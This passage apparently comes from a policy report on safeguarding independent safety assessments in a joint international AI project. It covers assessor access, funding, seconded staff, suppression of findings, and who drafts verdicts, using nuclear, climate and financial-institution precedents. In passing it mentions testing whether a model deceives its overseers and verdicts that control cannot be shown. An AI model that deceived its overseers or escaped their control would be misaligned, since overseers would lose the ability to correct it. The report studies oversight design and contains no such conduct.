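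The host country's own laws could still keep foreign assessors from the model. The American restrictions in June applied even to foreigners who worked for American AI companies, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani account of Financial Times reporting. A similar order in the country hosting a joint project would lock out every foreign assessor and leave only the host's citizens to judge the model. The host would need to exempt the assessors from such orders in its domestic law before the project started, and to promise them visas and security clearances.

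A clear legal right of access doesn't guarantee access, as Iran's restrictions on nuclear inspectors have shown. The treaty also needs a consequence that takes effect without a vote. For example, it could allow a model to run on the project's research computers only while the assessors have full access to it. If they reported a refusal and nobody restored access within 48 hours, permission to run the model would lapse. A government in a hurry would then delay its own model by obstructing the assessors. In the British case, by contrast, Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 on schedule without the Institute's test.

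Automatic suspension would also work in a genuine security emergency. If spies had broken into the test environment, the project might have good reason to shut everyone out for a week, and it would also have good reason to stop the model during that time.

Governments would probably respond by obstructing the assessors less openly. They could withhold some of the logs, or grant access through a connection too slow to use. The treaty would have to specify what the assessors receive in terms anyone can check, such as hours of computing time and named categories of records. A small panel of judges or auditors could settle disputes within a few days, and could also restrain assessors who kept asking for irrelevant material.

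A government that wanted the project to stall could abuse the suspension rule. If the host were losing an argument over who should receive the model, it might lock out the assessors to trigger a suspension. Keeping a second copy of the test environment in another member's territory would reduce this danger, though it would give thieves another copy to steal. The rule also stops only activity that the project can switch off, so a host prepared to break the treaty could keep running the model on its own machines.

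### Who pays for the tests

International organisations have two main kinds of income. *Assessed contributions* are compulsory dues that members pay according to an agreed formula. *Voluntary contributions* are whatever a government or foundation chooses to give, and donors often *earmark* them for a particular purpose. Earmarking can influence findings because it determines which questions an organisation can afford to investigate. In a joint AI project, a government could pay generously for tests of whether a model helps people make weapons and give nothing for tests of whether it deceives its overseers. The assessors would then look well funded but lack the money to reach a verdict on alignment.

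The World Health Organization came to depend heavily on voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions, which member states are obliged to pay, supplied only about 16 per cent of its budget in 2020–21, and donors had earmarked most of the rest. The United States was the largest contributor in 2022–23, giving about $1.28 billion, of which less than a fifth was assessed. The United States could therefore withdraw most of its support without breaking any financial obligation.

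President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025. That May, the other members approved a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, a fifth less than the $5.3 billion originally proposed. By November, WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026. The American departure accounts for only part of the reduction, because other donors were also cutting aid. It shows how much of an organisation's capacity can depend on one government, although it was not an attempt to change a particular scientific finding. Staff at any similar body would be aware of that dependence when writing about the government concerned.

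WHO's members had already begun to reduce this dependence on voluntary contributions. In 2022 they agreed to raise assessed contributions gradually to half of the 2022–23 core budget, with a target date of 2030–31. They approved increases of 20 per cent in 2023 and again in 2025. Assessed contributions are more predictable than voluntary ones, but a government can still refuse to pay them. The United States owed about $260 million for 2024 and 2025 when it left WHO. When it campaigned against Bustani, it owed the OPCW half of its contribution for that year.

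A joint project could collect several years of the testing budget before training begins, so that withholding a payment would not affect testing of the current model. An endowment of €2.5 billion would go further, providing €100 million a year indefinitely if it earned 4 per cent a year after inflation. The endowment would equal about 8 per cent of what the Centre for Future Generations expects its proposed European institution to cost in the first three years. Members would have to pay for it before receiving anything from the project, when money for computers might seem more urgent.

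An endowment's income might also fall behind the cost of testing. If that cost grew by 30 per cent a year, it would more than double in three years. Reserving a fixed share of the project's computing power for the assessors would keep up better, since their allowance would rise with the size of the models. The assessors would need to control those machines themselves, because a host that managed the queue could put the safety tests last.

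Governments sometimes withhold money because an organisation wastes it, and assessors whose funding is secure have less reason to spend it well. Independent auditors could report to the council on spending, and the council could then change the budget for future years without affecting the current assessment.

### Staff on loan

Few people can test advanced AI models, and companies pay them more than governments do, so a new technical body would be tempted to borrow them. In a *secondment*, an employer lends someone to another organisation for a fixed period. UN agencies also use *cost-free experts*, specialists whom a government provides at its own expense. This gives the IAEA skills that its regular budget might not cover.

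A government that lends an expert to the assessors has power over the expert's later career, and it can also learn which tests are planned and pass the details to the developers. It may also be able to recall the expert early. If 12 of a project's 20 testers came from the host country, the host could stop an assessment by recalling them, and the rules on dismissal would not cover the recall.

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began searching for Iraq's banned weapons in 1991. Governments lent it inspectors and analysts, and mostly continued to pay them. These experts knew the subject well and uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having. But in early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq, which damaged the commission's claim to be independent.

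In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees. It received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's supervised oil sales, so it didn't depend on a few governments for people or money. When its inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they reported no evidence of active weapons programmes, contrary to American claims. Independent staff and funding had protected this finding, but they gave the inspectors no power over the United States' decision to invade in March 2003.

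Assessors in a joint AI project could likewise employ the people who design the tests, run them and read the results. Britain's experience suggests that such a body can recruit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the Institute has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. But the Institute was able to offer them early access to the most advanced models, and a body that lost such access might soon lose its staff.

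A complete ban on seconded staff would probably be too strict, since the only expert on a new training method might work for a member government. Seconded experts could advise on particular questions without seeing the unpublished tests or signing the verdict. The assessors should also be able to finish their work if any one government recalled all its staff at once.

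## Safety findings suppressed inside secret state programmes

A government can suppress a safety finding even when the assessors had the staff, money and access they needed. Secrecy laws let officials classify a finding without explaining why, and anyone who reveals it may go to prison. In 1957 the British government withheld a report on a reactor fire because the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, feared that publishing it would harm a nuclear partnership with the United States.

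### The Windscale fire

The two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, made plutonium for Britain's nuclear weapons. Each was a block of graphite with channels for uranium fuel, cooled by fans that blew air through the channels and up a tall chimney. Radiation gradually stores energy in graphite, so the operators sometimes had to heat a reactor to release that energy safely. On 8 October 1957, during one of these releases, they applied nuclear heating a second time. Two days later they found that the fuel was burning.

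Tom Tuohy, the deputy manager, looked into the core through inspection holes and judged that about 120 channels were on fire. He tried carbon dioxide, which did little. He then used water, despite the risk of an explosion, and the fire died after he switched off the fans, according to a history of the accident in Nuclear Engineering International. Radioactive iodine had already escaped, and officials banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometres (Davies, 2017, *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*).

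The UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, set up a committee of inquiry under Sir William Penney. The committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits. It delivered its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* on 26 October, sixteen days after the operators found the fire.

Penney led the weapons group that used Windscale's plutonium, so he was hardly an outsider. Macmillan told Parliament that the committee's members had no connection with the part of the Authority that operated the reactors, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of debates. When the MP Harold Davies asked for a completely independent committee in future, Macmillan answered that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another (Hansard, 1957).

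The committee was still frank, and Macmillan wrote that its report had "been prepared with scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness". It concluded that the main cause of the fire was the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too quickly. It praised their firefighting, found no immediate damage to anyone's health and thought later harm very unlikely. But it also strongly criticised the equipment and the organisation.

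### A softer account for the public

The United States had ended its wartime nuclear partnership with Britain in 1946, and Macmillan was close to restoring it. He met President Eisenhower in Washington from 23 to 25 October, and they discussed exchanging information on nuclear weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Penney's report arrived on 26 October. Congress still had to amend the Atomic Energy Act before the exchange could begin.

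Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme, later found Macmillan's copy of the report in the files, with his annotations in red on every page. She told Barnaby (1998), in *No stranger to fall-out*, that Macmillan feared the accident would help the Americans who still opposed cooperation. Daxue Sun, an engineer at the site, quotes Macmillan as writing that publication might endanger Congress's agreement, but gives no source.

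On 8 November Macmillan promised Parliament "the fullest possible information" and published a White Paper, a government policy document, containing what he called a less technical version of the report. In his introduction he wrote that the original was a technical document about a defence installation and that publishing it would not be "in the national interest". He blamed the accident partly on inadequate instruments and partly on poor judgement by the operating staff, which he attributed to weak organisation.

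According to Nuclear Engineering International's history, the White Paper summarised the findings on the cause faithfully, and in 1988 a minister told Parliament that the newly opened files contained nothing new about the causes or effects (Hansard (1988)). But readers in 1957 couldn't see how serious the organisation's failings had been, or judge whether the operators deserved the blame. Hansard records that Viscount Stonehaven praised the White Paper in the House of Lords as exemplary and free of "whitewashing", though he had no original to compare it with.

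Arnold eventually called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" and concluded that the government had blamed the operators unfairly. Journalists looking for culprits had named at least one man who had been away throughout the crisis. The government also kept the report from Sir Christopher Hinton. By then he headed the electricity industry, which was building its own nuclear power stations.

It is less clear who asked for the softer account. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, based on the files released in 1988, describes Macmillan ordering a rewrite after members of the Authority expressed concern about the findings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's history, the Authority asked for full publication and Macmillan refused. The Authority's leaders may have disagreed among themselves or changed their minds. In both accounts, the prime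 minister made the decision. Officials then tried to recover every copy in circulation.

The files also revealed that an American atomic energy team had received information from the original inquiry while the British public had not. Macmillan could still have aimed to keep the findings from Congress, because he needed its votes and the visiting specialists may well have wanted the partnership as much as he did. The amended law took effect on 2 July 1958, according to the US Congress' *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958), and the two governments signed their agreement the next day. Nobody can know whether Congress would have rejected the amendment if it had read Penney's report.

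Some of the secrecy had a proper purpose. The report discussed cartridges used to make tritium, an ingredient of hydrogen bombs, and Soviet spies had already stolen Western nuclear secrets. An enemy would have learned much less from the criticism of instruments and management, and the committee could have moved the weapons details to a secret annex.

After the fire, the British government commissioned further reviews of the Authority's organisation, and the accident led to an independent nuclear inspectorate. So Macmillan could hide the report and still act on it. But in the opening example, the assessors deliver their verdict before anyone connects the model to the research computers. If one government hid that verdict, the others would lose their chance to prevent an accident.

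### An unfinished study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published WASH-740, a study estimating that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven, the laboratory that had produced the study, to update it. Congress would soon consider renewing the law that limited the industry's liability for accidents, and the AEC hoped that better safety equipment would lead to lower estimates.

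But the new reactors were several times larger and held more radioactive material. Brookhaven's worst-case estimate rose to as many as 45,000 deaths. AEC officials objected that this assumed every safety system would fail, and that nobody could say how unlikely that was. The objection was reasonable, but they could have published the estimate with that warning.

The AEC never issued a finished report. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the theoretical damage would be no less than in the 1957 study and might be substantially more, but he left out the new figures. The commissioners, their staff and the scientists at Brookhaven knew the figures. The public got the working papers only in 1973, after a lawyer for environmental groups threatened to sue.

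The study dealt with civil power stations, so it contained few military secrets, if any. The AEC could still avoid publishing it by leaving it as a draft. A joint AI project could prevent this by fixing a delivery date for each assessment. On that date the assessors would have to give every member whatever they had, including any unresolved questions.

### A warning without a deadline

In 1983, engineers starting the first reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, found that an emergency shutdown could briefly increase its power. The control rods slowed the reaction by absorbing neutrons, but a section of graphite hung below each one. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up for a few seconds.

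The chief designer informed the other power stations with reactors of this type, promised to change the design and suggested limits on how operators used the rods. INSAG-7, a 1992 reassessment by advisers to the IAEA, found that he had not made the changes and that the stations had not adopted the limits. On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button with nearly all the rods raised, and the power surged. Soviet officials at first mainly blamed the operators, as Macmillan had, but INSAG-7 shifted much of the responsibility to the design.

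The designer circulated the warning, so "suppression" does not describe what went wrong. People apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and nobody had to sign a decision to keep running the reactors unchanged. The reactor type descended from ones that made plutonium, which explains some of the secrecy around it, but a fault in the shutdown system was not a weapons secret. If outside specialists had known of the fault, they could have asked every year why it was still there.

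A joint project could assign each warning to a named official, with a deadline for fixing the problem. If the official missed the deadline, the activity would stop until the council recorded a vote to accept the risk.

### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its use of contractors. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. It said an internal review had found that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons.

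Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the office's staff might be too small to provide adequate oversight. Other critics noted that the office had recently decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the President's missile defence programme.

The timing is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove a motive. Hegseth gave the order openly, and there is no good evidence that he wanted to bury a particular finding, so "suppression" is the wrong word. The order did, however, reduce the office's capacity to make findings. Outsiders can count the staff but can't read the results, which must stay classified so that enemies can't exploit a weapon's weaknesses. If the remaining testers examined fewer weaknesses, the public would have little way of knowing.

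### Outsiders with security clearances

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board gives some outsiders access to secret work. Its members and staff hold clearances, and it stations inspectors at the main American weapons sites. Its recommendations are not binding, but it publishes most of them, so the Department of Energy usually has to explain in public why it has rejected one.

The board has had to rely on Congress, which is independent of the department, to defend its access. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting which facilities and documents the board could see. The board protested that the order conflicted with its legal mandate, and in 2019 Congress passed a law strengthening its right of access. The board also needed protection from its own chairman, Sean Sullivan, who in 2017 privately proposed to the White House that the government abolish it.

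An outside board for a joint AI project would need members with clearances from several countries, and no single government should be able to revoke all the clearances. If board members lose access, they should be able to tell every participating government without first getting the host's permission.

### Dissent within the project

Windscale is an early example of successful dissent. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at Britain's nuclear research centre, calculated what a fire would release through the planned chimneys, which had no filters. The chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly. Price took his figures to his own superiors, outside that committee, and the figures reached the centre's director, Sir John Cockcroft. After a trip to the United States, Cockcroft insisted on filters. Builders had to put them on top of the half-built chimneys, and Hinton's office mocked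 them as "Cockcroft's follies". During the 1957 fire, the filters trapped some of the radioactivity that would otherwise have escaped.

Price depended on finding a sympathetic director. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal process for differing professional opinions, which Hastings-Woodhouse recommends as a model for an American AI project. A panel of three examines the objection. Its members should understand the technical issue and, ideally, work outside the objector's chain of command. The objector can appeal a rejection. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers this process to channels that only deliver a complaint to managers, because those place little obligation on anyone to respond.

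Fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using dissent channels in American agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that retaliation has occasionally happened, although most agencies formally prohibit it. She proposes letting a representative argue the case so that the objector can stay anonymous. In a team of 20 testers, though, managers might easily guess who ran a particular experiment.

The legal protection is also uncertain. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower cases, has called the question of whether the law covers dissent channels "untested". Contractors are protected when they report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An assessor who can say only that nobody has shown a model to be safe might not qualify. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less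 likely.

In a joint project, a government could still punish an objector at home under its own secrecy laws. Each member would therefore have to promise in the treaty not to prosecute people for using the channel, and to put that promise into domestic law. The protection could cover disclosures to the other members and the outside board but not to the press, which would give governments less reason to fear that the channel would spread dangerous technical details.

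### More than one recipient

Penney's committee reported to the Authority, which passed the report to the prime minister. Parliament had no right to see it. By contrast, American law requires the Pentagon's test office to send its annual report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress at the same time. If the report is classified, the office must also write an unclassified version. The Secretary may add comments but cannot hold the report back. A major weapons programme also cannot enter full production until the office has reported on it, though the report does not have to be favourable.

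Such reports can travel quickly even when they are secret. In 1959 the United States created the CRITIC system for urgent intelligence warnings. Within a year, it had cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for discoveries of dangerous AI abilities that would send each warning to the President and the teams responsible for oversight at the same time. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it to its final recipients. An AI project that copied this arrangement would give one agency the power to stop a warning.

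She also wants regular reports, perhaps every quarter and whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount. A schedule would help against suppression, because recipients who expect a report on 1 April will notice if it doesn't come, but might never learn of an unscheduled report that was withheld.

### A date for release

The government opened the Windscale papers to the public in January 1988, under a rule that released most government records after 30 years. According to Hansard, it still withheld a limited number. Arnold had persuaded officials to release the papers on the accident together, because she expected a gradual release to cause more misunderstanding. She told Barnaby that a well-known man had pressed her to omit the passage in her book on how unfairly the government had treated the workers.

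Thirty years is far too long to keep an AI verdict secret, because by then it would be too late to use it to stop the model. Publishing it sooner would at least let assessors of later models see what had happened, and officials might be more careful if they expected to still be in office when the record appeared. The treaty could require each verdict to be published after one year unless a large majority of members voted to extend the secrecy, with a separate vote on the technical annexes. A government that wanted to hide an embarrassing verdict would then need other members' votes, which it would not need if secrecy were indefinite by default.

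The project could also publish a *cryptographic hash* of each report on the day the assessors finish it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different string. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but anyone could later use it to check that the released version matched the original. It wouldn't detect changes made before the assessors finished.

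### When several states hold the same report

Macmillan could try to recall every copy because nearly all were held by people who answered to his government. If six governments receive a report at the same time, none can recall the others' copies or give the others an altered text. A government that wants to hide the findings from the public must persuade the other five to keep quiet.

How much this helps depends on whether the governments decide independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a suppressed verdict. If all six decide separately, the chance that the verdict stays secret is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. If four act together, only three separate decisions remain, and the chance rises to 0.8^3, or about 51 per cent. If all six act together, it is 80 per cent. Adding members with the same interests would therefore do little to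 make suppression harder.

The Windscale episode suggests that one condition for collusion is that the recipient of a finding wants the same deal as the government hiding it. The American team had information that would have embarrassed Macmillan but no obvious reason to publish it. In a joint AI project, fear of a common rival could give every member a motive to hide a finding. In the opening example, the government that needs help in a trade dispute might stay silent as a favour.

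Even a rival state that learns of an accident may keep it secret. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet Union's Mayak weapons complex, and the authorities evacuated 10,000 people. Davies notes that the Soviet government did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989. The CIA had reports of an accident there by about 1960 but did not make them public. The agency may have wanted to protect its sources, and some critics suspect that it also wanted to protect the American nuclear industry from public alarm.

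Collusion is least likely when at least one member would suffer from the danger but share little of the gain. Such a member needs the full report and the legal freedom to use it. Intelligence-sharing agreements commonly forbid recipients to pass information on without the supplying government's consent. If a joint project adopted that rule without exceptions, the host could send every member a negative verdict and still prevent them from showing it to their parliaments. The treaty should therefore treat safety verdicts as the property of all members, and let each government brief a cleared committee of its parliament without asking the others.

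## Who writes the conclusion and who may change it

A finding that reaches every government on the same day may still mislead them if some of them helped write it. In the opening example, a government might propose replacing "we cannot show control" with "the model stayed within its limits in all thousand trials". The new sentence is true, but it omits the only part of the verdict that would stop the project.

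Whether a government can make such a change depends on who writes the conclusion. International bodies have divided this job between experts and states in at least four ways.

| Example | Who draws the conclusion | What a government can do if it dislikes the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Each state for itself | Interpret the data differently |
| Chemical attacks in Syria | Experts | Reject the report in public |
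| Climate summaries | Experts and governments together | Block the sentence |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts | Send comments |

### Leaving the judgement to states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna already runs most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network records vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material. The organisation's International Data Centre uses the recordings to compile lists of events for the states that signed the treaty. Under the treaty's protocol, those states make the final judgement on what an event was. After North Korea exploded a bomb in September 2017, the organisation reported the time, place and strength of an unusual seismic event, and governments announced that it was a nuclear test.

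The data centre uses standard criteria, such as an event's depth, to screen out larger events that look natural. It labels others "not screened out" or "insufficient data". "Not screened out" means only that the criteria haven't shown the event to be harmless, not that it was a nuclear explosion. Assessors might similarly report that they haven't shown a model to be safe. A government can also ask the centre to apply that government's own criteria to the shared data, but this doesn't change the list that everyone else receives.

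Because the centre accuses nobody, governments have less reason to put pressure on it, but they can still interfere with the data. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, Russian stations that detect radioactive particles stopped transmitting. Other governments expected the same data and could see that it was missing, and the organisation's head confirmed the gap. Russia replied that supplying the data was voluntary.

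An AI project could similarly give every member the test records. Many countries have seismologists, but far fewer have people who could interpret a thousand transcripts from a frontier model. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Governments that couldn't assess the evidence themselves would probably adopt an ally's interpretation. A government that wanted to proceed wouldn't have to contradict an expert conclusion, because there would be none.

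### Letting experts name the culprit

The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could establish whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, but not who was responsible. A joint inquiry by the OPCW and the UN, which began in 2015, blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. The inquiry needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, and it closed after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewals in October and November 2017.

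Other governments then moved the question to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's secretariat identify the perpetrators. As in the vote to remove Bustani, the two-thirds rule excluded abstentions, so 71 votes were enough. If the rule had required two-thirds of all 193 members, the proposal would have needed 129 votes and failed.

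The resulting OPCW Investigation and Identification Team publishes its conclusions without asking governments to approve them. It names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that party was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would use. In April 2020 it concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. The states thus decided how to respond to a finding the experts had made. However, Syria refused to cooperate with the team, and Russia rejected its authority.

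The earlier inquiry failed because its mandate expired by default, so Russia didn't have to discredit the finding or persuade anyone else to vote against the investigators. A joint AI project should therefore make its assessors' mandate to state conclusions permanent unless governments vote to remove that mandate.

### Approving the text line by line

The IPCC's scientists write reports of more than a thousand pages on climate research, each with a summary for policymakers of about 30 pages. Governments accept the long report as a whole but must approve every line of the summary by consensus. The IPCC (2024) describes this as a dialogue between the scientists and the governments that will use the reports.

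Approval usually takes about five days. Staff project the text on a screen, and the people who wrote each passage sit on the podium while delegates propose changes. The authors judge whether a proposal fits the full report, according to *The Politics of Approval*, a study of these sessions. If the delegates still disagree, some of them negotiate with the authors in a small group outside the hall.

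The authors' judgement gives them real power over accuracy. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken a finding that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. One proposal was to delete "very", which on the IPCC's scale would have lowered the stated probability from above 90 per cent to above 66 per cent. The word stayed, but at another session that year a scientist reportedly walked out after objections from the same two governments had lowered the stated certainty of a different finding, though accounts of that episode differ.

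A government that objects alone may also have to object publicly. At a session in Madrid in 1995, the head of the Saudi delegation, Mohammad Al Sabban, reopened text that other delegates had settled with the authors in his absence. He told one of the authors, Ben Santer, that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia dropped its objection to the sentence when it faced the prospect of being the only country named in a footnote.

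Preparing for objections also helps. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted over time. *Changing climate change* reports that this passage was one of the last to be approved, and its interviews show that the passage's authors had expected resistance and prepared for it. The passage grew from 145 words to 275.

That count comes from Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries and found that all had grown, by 17 to 53 per cent. They counted 886 revisions in the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. Its authors had made 598 of them before the session, mostly for clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288 came from the session and more often concerned policy relevance,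 extra examples and emphasis.

These figures suggest that governments mostly add to the text rather than censor it. However, Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* mentions that one of the researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote the 2014 summary. He was therefore helping to classify changes to his own group's work. A count of revisions also gives a clearer phrase the same weight as a lost conclusion.

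### What the authors could not save

Another summary from 2014, on ways to reduce emissions, shows the limits of the authors' power. Governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the summary's grouping of countries could affect how much each would have to do. The draft included figures showing emissions by countries' income. Some developing countries with growing economies and emissions wanted to keep an older division that put most of the burden on rich countries.

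A small group discussed the matter for three days without agreeing, so the figures and all the related paragraphs were removed. *The Politics of Approval* reports four deleted figures, whereas Mach and colleagues count three whole figures and ten panels. They also found that the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The summary as a whole still grew by 27 per cent.

The authors couldn't stop governments from deleting true statements by insisting on accuracy, because the remaining text was still accurate. Some authors published the missing figures in the journal *Science*, and the one who had written the deleted text on cooperation posted it on his blog. These protests affected other scientists more than governments, which had already kept the material out of the document they would use in negotiations. Assessors in a secret AI project wouldn't be able to publish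 deleted findings in a journal.

IPCC members accept these drawbacks because governments that have agreed to every line may find it harder to dismiss the result. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes government endorsement as a key part of the IPCC's perceived success. But endorsement doesn't always bind governments. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and in December the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at UN climate talks.

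Approval also favours governments with enough staff to attend every small group. Of the hundred or so governments present at recent sessions, only about 30 took a substantial part. An AI project with six members would suffer less from this, but consensus would be more dangerous there. A single government that wanted the model could block the sentence "we cannot show control", even if it would lose an honest vote on whether to proceed.

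### Keeping the pen with the experts

The International AI Safety Report came out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chairs it, and around a hundred experts contribute. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominate people to an advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. The experts have full discretion over the content, so a government can argue against a sentence but can't remove it. The experts published their first full report in January 2025 and the second a year later, whereas an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years.

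Much then depends on the chair, who leads the writing, and on the British government, which provides the secretariat. The report reviews existing evidence and doesn't decide whether a particular model may move to its next stage, so a government has less to gain from changing the report than from changing a verdict on a model it wants to use soon.

The UN's scientific panel on AI also reviews existing research instead of testing models. UN bodies screened more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 seats, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The General Assembly appointed the list he chose on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States, which had asked for the vote, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but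 abstained because it thought the Russian nominee had a conflict of interest, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

The members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. But the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, and all their terms end on the same day in February 2029. If the political mood changes, the Assembly could therefore replace the whole panel at once, which staggered terms would prevent.

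Governments also disagreed about how closely to supervise the panel. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they wanted governments to give some administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence. The founding resolution left out the rules of procedure, so the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs had to write them. During the February debate, Britain urged the members to agree on how to handle disagreements and to publish the procedure. Writing its own rules keeps the panel at a distance from governments, but it also lets a government that dislikes a report complain that nobody agreed to the method.

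The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, with a fuller one due in 2027. Its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Bengio still gave an uncomfortable message at the report's release, saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

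For a verdict on one model, though, consensus among experts could hide as much as consensus among governments. In the earlier example, five assessors put the risk of losing control at 0.1, 0.5, 2, 5 and 20 per cent. The highest minimum all five could sign is "at least 0.1 per cent". A council with a limit of 1 per cent might find that reassuring, although three of the five think the risk is above the limit.

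### Pressure without a government edit

Governments can influence a text even when they have no right to approve it. The World Bank's staff used to publish *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2017 Chinese officials complained about China's position while the Bank was asking its members for more capital. China was about to fall to 85th in the next edition, but staff changed some of China's data, and the country kept its published rank of 78th.

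In September 2021, WilmerHale, the law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, attributed the changes to pressure from senior staff in the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive. Georgieva, who had since become head of the IMF, said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the evidence, decided it did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her in office. The Bank stopped publishing the ranking.

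According to WilmerHale, the pressure on the staff came from their own managers, at a time when the Bank needed money. A rule that only stops governments from instructing assessors would not prevent this, because the project's own director, worried about next year's budget, might ask the assessors to reconsider their method.

A single case can't show how often this happens. In *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008) tested whether errors in the IMF's growth and inflation forecasts depended on how often a country voted with the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, in the UN General Assembly. They studied forecasts for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005, and calculated each error by subtracting the actual outcome from the forecast. IMF staff produce these forecasts by starting with an economic model and then adjusting the results by judgement.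 Low inflation makes a government look competent, so an inflation forecast that is too low improves its image.

The clearest pattern appeared before elections. In one of the study's two main estimates, an approaching election changed the inflation forecast, relative to the outcome, by about 5.8 − 11.1*v* percentage points, where *v* is the share of votes in which the country agreed with the United States. The forecast rose by about 3.6 points for a country that agreed 20 per cent of the time and fell by about 2 points for one that agreed 70 per cent of the time. The effect changed sign at about 52 per cent agreement. Average agreement was 35 per cent, so most governments got less flattering forecasts before an election, and only those that voted with the United States more than about half the time got better ones.

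Kenya voted with the United States 21 per cent of the time and held an election in 2002. The estimates imply that its voting record and the election would together make the inflation forecast 2.7 points too high. The forecast was in fact 3 points too high, in a year when inflation was only 2 per cent.

The evidence for favours to allies is weaker than for harsher treatment of other countries. In the study's other main estimate, the pre-election benefit to the closest allies just missed statistical significance. Countries that voted with the United States also received more optimistic growth forecasts, but that result reversed when the researchers left out countries with poor credit ratings. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their statistics whether anyone deliberately changed a particular forecast.

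They found some evidence that the IMF was also protecting itself. In one of the main estimates, countries that owed a larger share of the IMF's outstanding loans received lower inflation forecasts, perhaps because higher forecasts would have made the lending look unwise. A joint project that had spent billions on a model would have a similar reason to want favorable findings about that model, whatever its member states wanted.

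The researchers were cautious about reform because powerful countries may pay for international institutions partly because they can influence them, and the alternative to a biased institution might be none at all. This is a serious argument for giving the largest contributors more votes, but a weaker one for secretly changing findings, since a forecast or safety verdict is of little use to anyone who suspects it has been adjusted. The researchers also warned that systematic bias would damage the IMF's credibility.

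### Protecting the wording

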